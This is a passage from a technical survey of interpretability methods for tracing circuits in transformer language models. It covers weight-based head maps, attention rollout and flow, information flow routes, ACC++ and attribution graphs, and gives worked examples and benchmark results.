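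A "false" edge here is one whose score the bell curve can explain, so the 5% limit doesn't mean that 95% of the edges carry information when the model runs. The fitted curve can also hide real connections, because if most pairs in a group communicate, the median is high and a typical pair doesn't stand out. Wang therefore doesn't select edges from the embedding, which nearly every head reads.

The 1,051 edges connect 133 of the 144 heads into one network. Wang used a standard algorithm to divide this network into communities, which are groups of heads with more links among themselves than their total numbers of links would predict. The algorithm found five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers. Repeating the search from different random starts gave similar but not identical groups. Heads in distant layers were more likely to be linked than heads in nearby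 ones. The algorithm for selecting edges linked about 6% of pairs in neighbouring layers and 14% of pairs ten layers apart.

The algorithm was given no labels for what each head does, yet one community of 30 heads contains all five known induction heads, the previous-token head L4H11 and two of the three heads that copy the name in the IOI task.

### Removing a community

Wang tested whether this community does what its best-known members do by giving GPT-2 small a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict only the copy, and only by using the first block. Wang measured the induction gain, which is the model's average loss on the first block minus its average loss on the second. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. It is measured in nats, and each additional nat divides that probability by about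 2.7.

Wang removed sets of heads by holding their output at its average, and compared each set with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer:

| Heads removed | Induction gain lost | Median loss of gain for random sets | Added loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| L4H11 only | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
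| L4H11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

The map found heads that a search for induction heads alone would miss. But one strong edge can be a poor measure of how much the model depends on a head. L4H11 is the top-ranked writer into the key of every induction head, yet the model does almost as well without it. Removing the other 24 heads isn't clearly worse than removing random ones, since removing one of the random sets eliminated 36.1% of the gain. Removing L4H11 together with the 24 does far more damage than we'd expect from the two separate removals, so L4H11 and some of the other heads can apparently compensate for each other.

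The test provides more evidence about the group of heads than about its edges, because Wang removed heads rather than connections. Wang also chose this community because it contained the induction heads, and the functions of the other four are unknown.

Results from other models are mixed. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the corresponding community destroyed 93.4% of the gain, while removing random sets destroyed 2.0% and removing the five best induction heads destroyed 4.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads, so random sets matched by layer must include many of its members, and removing these sets destroyed 90.5% of the gain. Removing random sets of the same size from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets was nearly as damaging as removing the community, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

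Wang also ran a smaller test on neurons, ranking all those in GPT-2 small by how strongly they couple into the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 destroyed less than 1% of the gain. Removing the top 1,000 destroyed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. The scores therefore identify a relevant population of neurons, though no small group of them is critical.

### Deleting two directions from the stream

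The weights can also show which directions in the stream many units share. Wang added up each direction's squared coupling with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, and with the embeddings and unembedding, to find the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals. Induction depends on the order of tokens, so Wang chose the two directions whose coupling to position was strongest relative to their coupling to token identity. Wang then removed both from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

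| Model | Induction gain lost | Added loss on ordinary text (nats) | Gain lost with two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 3.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 0.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 0.2% |

Two of the 4,096 dimensions in Pythia-6.9B are clearly important, but removing them damages far more than induction. The loss rises by 8.6 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 5,000. A model in that state can do very little, so its failure at induction is weak evidence about what the two dimensions are for.

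The evidence is better for GPT-2 small. There, the deletion raised the loss by 1.6 nats, a factor of about five in perplexity. Deleting the two directions in which the stream's activity varies most destroyed slightly less of the gain and raised the loss by 7.0 nats. Removing the 30-head community still hurt induction more and ordinary prediction less. The Pythia results also don't come from the weights alone. These models have no positional embedding in the stream, so Wang estimated the position directions from the models' activity on random tokens.

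### Connections that the model never uses

The main objection to all these maps is that the model may never use the connections they show. The coupling coefficient treats all input directions to the writer as equally likely. On real text, a head may receive input in only a few of these directions, and two strongly connected neurons may never both matter on the same sentence.

Superposition makes the problem worse, because it leaves edges in the weights that are only noise. This interference is easiest to see between transcoder features. The edge from feature i to a later feature j has two factors:

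contribution of i to j = a_i × V_ij, where V_ij = (write direction of i) · (read direction of j).

The virtual weight V_ij is fixed, while the activation a_i changes with the input. A feature about French text and one about board games might have a large virtual weight between them only because their vectors happen to align. If the French feature is never active when the board-game feature could be, that weight never affects the model's output. Dictionaries can have millions of features, so many of the largest virtual weights into a feature may have no effect on the output.

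One way to reduce interference is to draw only features that are active on a narrow kind of text, such as two-digit sums. Another is to weight the connections by how often features are active together. Anthropic's interpretability team does this with target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

E stands for the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of i, with each token weighted by the activation of j. Suppose j is active on only two tokens, with activations of 2 and 1. Feature A has a virtual weight of 0.5 to j but is inactive on both tokens, so its TWERA is 0. Feature B has a virtual weight of 0.1 and an activation of 4 on both tokens. Its TWERA is 0.1 × (2 × 4 + 1 × 4) / (2 + 1) = 0.4, so it ranks above A despite its smaller virtual weight.

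This removes much of the interference but creates other problems. B would rank highly even if it had little to do with j, because the two tend to be active together. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Insights* that TWERA values can differ substantially from the virtual weights and depend on the text used to compute them.

TWERA also misses inhibition. If a feature with a large negative virtual weight always turns j off, the two are never active together and the score is 0, even though the connection matters. It also covers only the direct path through the stream at one token position, leaving out information that attention heads carry from other positions. Even so, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a test in which TWERA modestly improved predictions of which feature would change a model's answer.

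### Comparing weight edges with edges on a prompt

Golimblevskaia and colleagues tried to avoid co-activation statistics altogether. Their method, WeightLens, assumes that a virtual weight is meaningful only if it is much larger than the other weights into the same feature. This resembles Wang's comparison of each pair with its peers. WeightLens collects tokens that might activate a feature, either directly through the embedding or through earlier features with outlying virtual weights. It then runs the model on each token alone and keeps the ones that activate the feature. This check requires running the model but doesn't require a collection of text.

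For a feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on the word "all", one graph was built from the weights and another from activity on the prompt "The team completed all". Two strong connections, from features in layers 16 and 18, appeared in both graphs. The prompt graph also had edges that depended on the preceding words.

The weights were misleading about direct connections from tokens to the layer-20 feature. The tokens with the largest weights into it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. On the prompt, the largest contribution came from the embedding of "all" (8.91), closely followed by the layer-18 feature (8.03). For the layer-18 feature, the weights matched what happened on the prompt. Its strongest token connections were to forms of "all", and the embedding of "all" contributed 60.67, far more than anything else.

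This is one feature on one prompt, so we can't use it to estimate how often weight edges and prompt edges agree. But it shows that a large weight can be right for one feature and meaningless for another in the same short path. Other examples were similar. For instance, one of the strongest connections into a layer-21 feature for plant-dwelling insects came from a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

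The check on single tokens can also reject connections that make sense. For example, one layer-3 feature is active on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, and a feature for words such as "plots" connects strongly to it. But "plots" on its own doesn't activate the layer-3 feature. The connection may matter only when the surrounding text is code, or it may not matter at all, and the weights alone aren't enough to tell which.

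WeightLens found at least one working token for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the two newer models, it did worst in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. For the features it could describe, its descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those a language model wrote from examples of activating text. However, they more often missed some of the contexts in which a feature is active. Describing features from weights alone therefore works best for features that respond to particular words.

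### Training features to have few connections

Instead of filtering out interference afterwards, one can train transcoders whose features have few connections to begin with. Each feature takes input from a short list of earlier features, and the list is the same for every text. Training learns a mask M, which is 1 for connections that stay and 0 for all others:

input to j = Σ M_ij V_ij a_i

A penalty on the number of connections pushes most of the mask's entries to 0. A strong inhibitory connection can survive, unlike with TWERA, because the mask depends on how much a connection helps reproduce the model's activity, not on whether two features are active together.

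Training uses two versions of the features. In one, each feature is computed directly from the original model's activity, while in the other it receives input only through the mask. A further penalty keeps the two versions close. Without it, the masked features could learn to imitate the model's activity by a different route, and the graph would look clean but misrepresent how information flows in the original model.

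A first trial on Pythia-70M gave mixed results. As expected, allowing more connections reduced the reconstruction error, but even without a mask the error stayed above that of ordinary dictionaries, because errors in one layer carry into the next. The features examined by hand came from a version with about 100 connections per feature. Many of their connections made sense, but they may be no more informative than the largest virtual weights between ordinary features. A large share of the features never activated, which makes it hard to judge the idea itself.

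A more basic difficulty is that dictionaries often divide a broad concept into narrow features. If a dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a later feature that responds to any animal needs a connection from each of these features, so its list of connections can't be short. The trial also used the original model's attention patterns, so the graph can show what information a head moved between two tokens but not why the head attended to one of them.

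## Tracing one prediction back through attention heads and token positions

Recording the model's activity as it runs on a prompt shows which connections it could have used for that text, because the recording includes the size of each unit's output and where each head attended. The simplest graph from this recording uses the attention weights as edges. If a head at the last word gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8, a thick arrow from "Mary" to the prediction seems justified.

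That arrow can be misleading. By the later layers, the vector at the position of "Mary" also holds information that heads have brought in from other words. The attention weight doesn't depend on the size of the vector the head copies, so a head can attend strongly to a position and copy almost nothing from it.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with the first problem by following attention back through the layers to the input tokens. They average each layer's attention weights over its heads to get a matrix W, and then correct for the residual stream:

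A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

I is the identity matrix, which represents what each position keeps of its own vector. They assume the equal split rather than measuring it, and then offer two ways to combine the layers.

Attention rollout treats each entry of A as the fraction of information that passes along an edge. It multiplies the fractions along each path from an input token to the final position and adds up the paths. This amounts to multiplying the matrices layer by layer:

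rollout up to layer l = A_l × (rollout up to layer l − 1)

Attention flow treats the entries as edge capacities. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge. Because paths that share an edge also share its capacity, attention flow uses a standard maximum-flow algorithm, rather than a sum over paths, to find the most that could pass from the input token to the final position.

Suppose there are two tokens and two layers, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The second token's attention weight on the first is 0.6 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. After the correction, these weights are 0.3 and 0.1. Information from the first token can move to the second token in the first layer and then stay there (0.3, then 0.9), or stay in place and move in the second layer (1, then 0.1). Rollout gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.37. Flow gives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The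 raw attention weight in the last layer is only 0.2.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. The last layer's raw attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment classifier, where they used input gradients as the measure of importance, no method had a correlation above 0.14.

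Every token in those models can attend to every other, but tokens in a language model can attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias both methods toward the start of the text. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) found this bias in four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. They replaced words in a prompt with similar ones and measured how the model's preference for its answer changed. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, regardless of their content.

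The bias comes from the number of paths. In a 28-layer model, 28 paths lead to the last position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Any score that pools all the paths will therefore tend to favour early tokens. (Abnar and Zuidema suggested correcting for how many positions can read each token, which Jin and colleagues didn't test.)

Jin and colleagues did better by scoring each token using only the path with the lowest total resistance, where an edge's resistance is 1 divided by its weight. In the two-token example, the path that crosses over in the first layer has a resistance of 1/0.3 + 1/0.9 = 4.4 and the other has 1/1 + 1/0.1 = 11, so only the first counts. Across nine sets of prompts, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.52–0.68 with the measured effects. The correlations for rollout, flow and plain distance from the answer never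 exceeded 0.37.

Much of that success comes from picking out the few words that hold the answer. Among the other words in the synthetic prompts, the correlation was only 0.19–0.33. The prompts were also short (307 tokens or fewer), and every answer was a single token.

A path through attention weights still leaves out the MLPs and what the heads copy. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) adds that maximum flow can't represent one unit's contribution canceling another's, because capacities can't be negative, and that it measures how much could travel along a route instead of how much arrives.

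### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita replace the attention weights with the vectors that heads and MLPs actually add to the stream. Besides a node for each token position after each layer, their graph has an intermediate one between the layer's heads and its MLP. The algorithm works backward from the prediction:

1. Run the model once on the prompt and save its activity.
2. Split each head's output by source token. The output is a sum of terms α_j f(x_j), where α_j is the attention weight on position j and f(x_j) is the vector the head would write if it attended only to that position. Each term becomes a separate vector.
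3. At each node, list the vectors that add up to it. After the attention heads, these are the previous stream at that position and one vector for each head and source token. After the MLP, they are the stream before the MLP and the MLP's output.
4. Give each of these vectors a share of the importance, using the formula below.
5. Start at the last layer's node for the final token. Keep every incoming edge whose importance is above a threshold, such as 0.04. Then move to the nodes where those edges begin and repeat, back to the embeddings.

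For a vector z that is part of a sum y, the formula is

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / (total proximity of all vectors in the sum)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Yu and Xia (2026) describe proximity in *Harmonic Circuit* as how much this sum shrinks when z is subtracted.

Take z₁ = (3, 0) and z₂ = (1, 1), whose sum is y = (4, 1). The size of y is 5. Removing z₁ leaves (1, 1), which has size 2, so the proximity of z₁ is 3. Removing z₂ leaves (3, 0), which has size 3, so the proximity of z₂ is 2. The importances are 3/5 = 0.6 for z₁ and 2/5 = 0.4 for z₂.

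Suppose a third unit writes (−2, 0), erasing most of what the first one wrote. The sum becomes (2, 1), and the three proximities are 1, 2 and 0. The first vector's importance drops to 0.33 and the second's rises to 0.67. The third vector's importance is 0, so it disappears from the graph, even though the sum would be (4, 1) without it. A head whose main effect is to erase information can therefore be missing from the routes.

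The threshold also applies to each node separately. An edge that supplies 5% of a node stays in the graph even if that node supplies only 5% of the next one, in which case the edge accounts for about 0.25% of the next node. The routes can therefore include long chains that contribute very little to the prediction.

The main advantage is speed, since tracing needs only one run of the model. Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 IOI prompts, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them. Tracing also changes nothing in the model, so it doesn't cause backup heads to take over and confuse the result.

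In GPT-2 small, the routes for IOI prompts consisted largely of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by intervention. The routes also included several heads that were active on nearly every prompt but were not in the earlier circuit. Most of these also appeared on prompts with three different names, which have no repeated name to detect, so they aren't specific to the task. Subtracting the routes for the three-name prompts removes them, but the result then depends on the comparison prompts, as it did for the greater-than task.

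### What the routes show in Llama 2

Because the method needs no comparison prompts, it can be applied to any text. Ferrando and Voita ran it on 1,000 sentences of web text with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each token, they listed the importance of every head and MLP, then placed the lists on a two-dimensional map with similar lists close together.

Function words such as "the" and "of" formed clusters by part of speech, so one can largely tell from the contributing units what kind of function word the model is reading. Nouns, verbs and other content words mostly shared one large cluster. The clusters matched the current token's part of speech better than the next token's.

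The map also separated the first token of a word from later ones. Llama 2 splits rarer words into several tokens, and some heads in its lower layers move information from a word's earlier tokens to its later ones. These heads and previous-token heads were among the most important in their layers. Ferrando and Voita define a previous-token head as one that draws more than half of its influence from the preceding token at least 70% of the time.

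In one stranger cluster, 823 of the 826 points were the first period in a text. At that position, heads and MLPs contributed almost nothing except in the first and last few layers. For later tokens, the period functioned like the special marker that opens every text. This happened even when the period didn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas".

Ferrando and Voita then compared which heads were important for different kinds of text. The heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important for web text. Other heads were important for code, and still others for non-English text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, but a few were active for only one of the two. The researchers found heads specialized for non-English text in general, but none for a particular language.

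The weights supported some of these labels. The code heads write mainly in directions that raise the logits of tokens such as "Xcode" and "iPhone", and some of the non-English heads promote tokens from several non-English languages. But Ferrando and Voita didn't test whether removing any of these heads would make Llama 2 worse at code or addition.

### A large contribution need not matter

An earlier tool, presented in *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023), shows what the vectors in such a graph hold by labelling each node with the token its vector would favour most if passed straight to the unembedding. For "The capital of Japan is the city of", the two largest heads in one layer of GPT-2 were labelled "Yamato" and "cities". Reading the vectors before and after that layer's attention heads in the same way showed the probability of "Tokyo" rising from under 1% to 25%. Katz and Belinkov keep the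 edges with the highest attention weights and the largest activations. Like proximity, these measure the size of a contribution rather than whether the answer depends on it.

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They adapted information flow routes to a graph of heads and MLPs and ranked the edges by importance. They then kept a growing share of the top edges, replaced the activity on all the others with activity from an altered prompt, and measured faithfulness each time. The score is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, so 0 is best.

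| Task and model | Information flow routes | Random edges | Gradient-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice about colors, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Easier science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

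The gradient-based method estimates how much the answer would change if an edge carried its activity from the altered prompt. It beat information flow routes in every row. The routes did slightly worse than random edges on two of the Llama tasks and on IOI in Gemma 2 2B (0.75, compared with 0.69 for random edges).

One reason is that a vector's size doesn't determine how much it affects the choice between "Mary" and "John". The test also favours methods that use the altered prompt, because swapping an edge's activity makes no difference if the edge carries the same information in both prompts, however large its contribution. In a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit, the two methods were equally good at telling the circuit's edges from the rest, each scoring 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So proximity finds real connections, but it's a poor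 guide to which ones a particular answer depends on.

Yu and Xia got a more favourable result in two models that write music as text. The models had to predict the root of the last chord in a progression that returns to its home chord. Yu and Xia scored the edges between tokens by proximity and, starting from the final position, repeatedly added the strongest available edge until every token was connected. The resulting graphs contained fewer than 6% of the edges between tokens. Cutting those edges removed most of the models' ability to predict the right chord, while cutting the same number of random edges had almost no effect.

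The random edges were a weak baseline, though, because every edge in the extracted graph lies on a path to the final position, while many random edges connect positions that may have little influence on the prediction. For the smaller model, the extracted edges mattered more than random ones in only about three quarters of the pieces.

### Why a head attends where it does

Information flow routes take the attention weights as given, so they don't show why a head attended to "Mary" instead of "John". With an induction head, the previous-token head's output might appear in the graph because it is a large part of the vector at "sat", but the graph wouldn't show that the induction head attended to "sat" because of that output.

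Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace these causes with a method called ACC++. It improves on attention-causal communication, or ACC, an earlier method by two of the same researchers. Both begin with the matrix W_QK, which gives the attention score xᵀ W_QK y between the current position and an earlier one. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into pairs of directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k, and the score splits with it:

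score = Σ σ_k (x · u_k)(y · v_k)

A head in GPT-2 small has up to 64 of these pairs. Each pair raises the score when x has a large component along u_k and y has a large component of the same sign along v_k.

The method depends on these directions being meaningful, but the decomposition is only a mathematical convenience and doesn't guarantee that. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) gives a reason to expect it. Among all single pairs of directions with a fixed strength, the pair that gives a particular x and y the highest score is the one aligned with x and y themselves. Training a head to match two features should therefore push a pair toward those features.

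*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) found that in trained Pythia models, a few pairs account for most of a head's preference for one token over others. This concentration develops during training and vanishes if the directions are rotated at random while their strengths are kept. The pairs that contribute most are often among the weakest, which is a problem for scores that give weak directions little weight, such as Wang's coupling coefficient.

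To explain why a head attends from one position to another, such as from the last "to" to "Kelly", ACC++ proceeds as follows:

1. Write the stream at "to" as a sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs and the embedding.
2. Project each output onto each direction u_k. Every combination of a unit and a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, 66 earlier sources and 64 directions give 4,224 candidates.
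3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight on "Kelly".
4. Remove the candidates one at a time, starting with the largest contribution, and recompute the attention weight after each removal. Stop when it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges into the head.
5. Do the same for the keys, using the directions v_k. Here each candidate is removed from every position the head could attend to, because the positions compete for attention.
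6. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote these signals, until there are no more heads to explain.

The whole trace starts from the units that write directly toward the answer's logit.

Step 3 has to account for this competition. The softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, responds only to differences between scores. Let c_ij be the amount that candidate i adds to the score of position j, and let p_j(t) be the attention weights after multiplying all the scores by t. As t goes from 0 to 1, attention goes from even to its actual pattern. Integrated gradients adds up the candidate's effect along the way:

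effect of i on position s = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) (c_is − Σ_j p_j(t) c_ij) dt

The bracket compares what the candidate adds to position s with what it adds to an average position. Suppose there are three positions, and one candidate adds 2 to the score of the first while another adds 2 to all three. The scores are then 4, 2 and 2, and the first position gets 79% of the attention. The first candidate receives all the credit for the rise from 33% to 79%, and the second receives none, because removing it would leave the attention weights unchanged.

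The threshold depends on the number of positions available. For IOI, Franco and colleagues used 2.5 divided by that number, so with 15 positions the head's attention weight has to fall to 0.17. Attention spread evenly would give each position 0.07. They chose the value by looking at where unusually strong attention begins in each model, and a lower value gives larger graphs. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. ACC++ applies an equivalent transformation to the stream vectors first, so each head still needs only one decomposition.

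### Smaller graphs, and signals in words

ACC chose directions and units separately and used a linear approximation in place of the softmax. Correcting both made the graphs much smaller:

| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| IOI, Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
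| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Greater-than, Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |
| "He" or "she", GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| "He" or "she", Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| "He" or "she", Gemma 2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

The smaller graphs matched circuits from earlier intervention studies about as well as ACC's did. Most signals used only one direction. Removing these signals changed the model's IOI performance far more than removing random signals did, even though the stream vectors kept almost the same direction and length. This is better evidence than proximity because it shows that the signals affect the answer.

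Part of the reduction comes from the stopping rule. If ten units contribute equally to a head's attention and removing three is enough to break it, the graph includes only those three. An ACC++ graph is therefore a set of signals that would break the head's attention if removed together, not a full list of the signals that produced it.

Because each signal has so few directions, researchers can study what it means. Franco and colleagues collected all the signals from 100 IOI prompts and searched a large body of text for the token pairs that matched each signal most strongly. One language model wrote a short description of each signal from its top 40 examples. A second model then judged whether the description fit each of 20 top examples and 20 random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the second model accepted the top examples more often than the random ones, with false discoveries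 held to 5%.

| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and descriptions of SAE features reached 0.76 in earlier work. "Interpretable" is therefore a weak standard, which a description can meet by being better than chance without being precise. Fewer than a third of the signals in Gemma 2, the largest of the three models, met it.

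The successful descriptions can still be informative. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues traced the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Head L9H9, which copies the right name, attends to "Kelly" because of a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Four earlier heads write this signal at "Kelly", and head L8H6 writes its counterpart at the last "to". Outside IOI, the signal responds to things like "A2" after "A1" in computer code. When the prompt names the two people in the opposite order, L9H9 receives different signals, and the circuits fall into separate groups by prompt format. (For this example, a stronger language model wrote the descriptions.)

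An ACC++ edge explains where a head attends but not what it copies, so the graph omits the sources of the copied information, and it also stops at MLPs. Franco and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 2B completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Near the end of the trace, an MLP writes a feature at "is" that makes head L18H5 attend to "Dallas", and the head then brings "Austin" to the last position. The graph doesn't show what led the MLP to write that feature.

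## Tracing one prediction through learned features and pieces of the weights

Traces through attention heads stop at MLPs because an MLP's neurons are nonlinear, so its output isn't a simple sum of its inputs' contributions. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by replacing every MLP with a transcoder. A newer method, adversarial parameter decomposition, keeps the MLPs and splits their weight matrices into small pieces.

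### Replacing the MLPs

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) pointed out that the graph for a given input is strictly linear if transcoders replace the MLPs and the attention weights stay fixed. One forward and one backward pass are enough to find a circuit in such a graph. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a full method on this idea, using a different type of transcoder.

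A feature in an ordinary, per-layer transcoder reads the stream at one layer and writes only to that layer's MLP output. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder also reads at one layer, but it has a separate write vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Its equations are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the rows of E_ℓ are the features' read vectors, and a_ℓ holds their activations. JumpReLU sets inputs below a learned threshold to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The vector ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of layer ℓ's MLP, and the columns of D_{k→ℓ} are the write vectors that features in layer k use for layer ℓ. Training reduces the prediction error while penalizing activity, so that few features are active at once.

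Cross-layer transcoders let a feature write to many layers because models often repeat a signal. In many models the stream's vectors grow longer from layer to layer, so the model must write a signal again to keep its relative size. With per-layer transcoders, every repetition becomes another node. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapsed these into features in the first layer.

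The cross-layer graph is easier to read but can hide real steps. In the same example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other repeatedly. The cross-layer graph does not show this loop. If the original model uses the loop, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

### Making the replacement exact for one prompt

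Running the model with transcoders instead of MLPs lets small errors accumulate from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build what they call a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, saving its attention weights and the factors by which layer normalization rescales the stream.
2. Compute which transcoder features are active at each token position.
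3. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the MLP's real output. Add the difference back as a constant, called an error node.
4. Hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their saved values.

The local replacement model now has exactly the same activity and output as the original. The error nodes would guarantee this match even if no feature were ever active, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. The procedure is useful because it makes the computation between one feature's activation and the next feature's input linear, with only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.

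The graph has four types of node: token embeddings, active features, error nodes and the logits of likely next tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

where a_s is the activation of s, d_{s,ℓ} is its write vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the read vector of t. The sum covers every layer that s writes to before t reads the stream. J_ℓ is a matrix that describes how a vector written at layer ℓ reaches t. It adds up all the possible paths. At each layer along a path, the vector either stays where it is or moves to another position through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's matrix W_OV. If both features are at the same token position, staying put at every layer gives the virtual weight between them.

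The edges into a feature add up to its input before JumpReLU. One backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges, so the compute needed grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

### A graph with three features

Suppose a model completes *The opposite of "hot" is* with "cold". Three features are active. One responds to the word "hot", one activates at the last position whenever the text asks for an opposite, and one promotes the word "cold". The numbers in this example are invented.

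A head at the last position gives "hot" an attention weight of 0.5. After passing through this head's W_OV, the write vector of the "hot" feature has a dot product of 1 with the read vector of "say cold". The weight between the two features is therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The "hot" feature has an activation of 4, so the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

| Source | Activation | Edge to "say cold" | Edge to the logit of "cold" |
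|---|---|---|---|
| "Hot" | 4 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |
| "Opposite" | 2 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × (−0.5) = −1 |
| Error node | – | 1 | 0 |
| "Say cold" | 6 | – | 6 × 1 = 6 |

The input to "say cold" is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, which is above its threshold, so its activation is also 6. The logit is 1 − 1 + 0 + 6 = 6.

A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their total influence on the output over all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they become shares. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence over paths of any length is

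B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example, the absolute values of the edges into the logit add up to 8, so "say cold" has an influence of 6/8 = 0.75. "Hot" has a direct share of 1/8 and supplies 2/6 of the input to "say cold", so its influence is 0.125 + 0.75 × 2/6 = 0.375. By the same calculation, "opposite" has an influence of 0.5 and the error node has an influence of 0.125.

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, adding them in order until they account for a chosen share of the total influence. The total here is 1.75, excluding the embeddings. A threshold of 95% keeps the three features and drops the error node. Ameisen and colleagues' default of 80% would also drop "hot", even though the answer depends on it, so a node missing from a pruned graph may still have affected the output. A second round removes weak edges between the remaining nodes. On typical prompts, the defaults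 leave about a tenth of the nodes and 1/500 of the edges.

The pruning threshold greatly affects the graph people see. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the graph had 236 nodes at a threshold of 95%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%. Completeness, the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from errors or pruned nodes, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then to 0.58.

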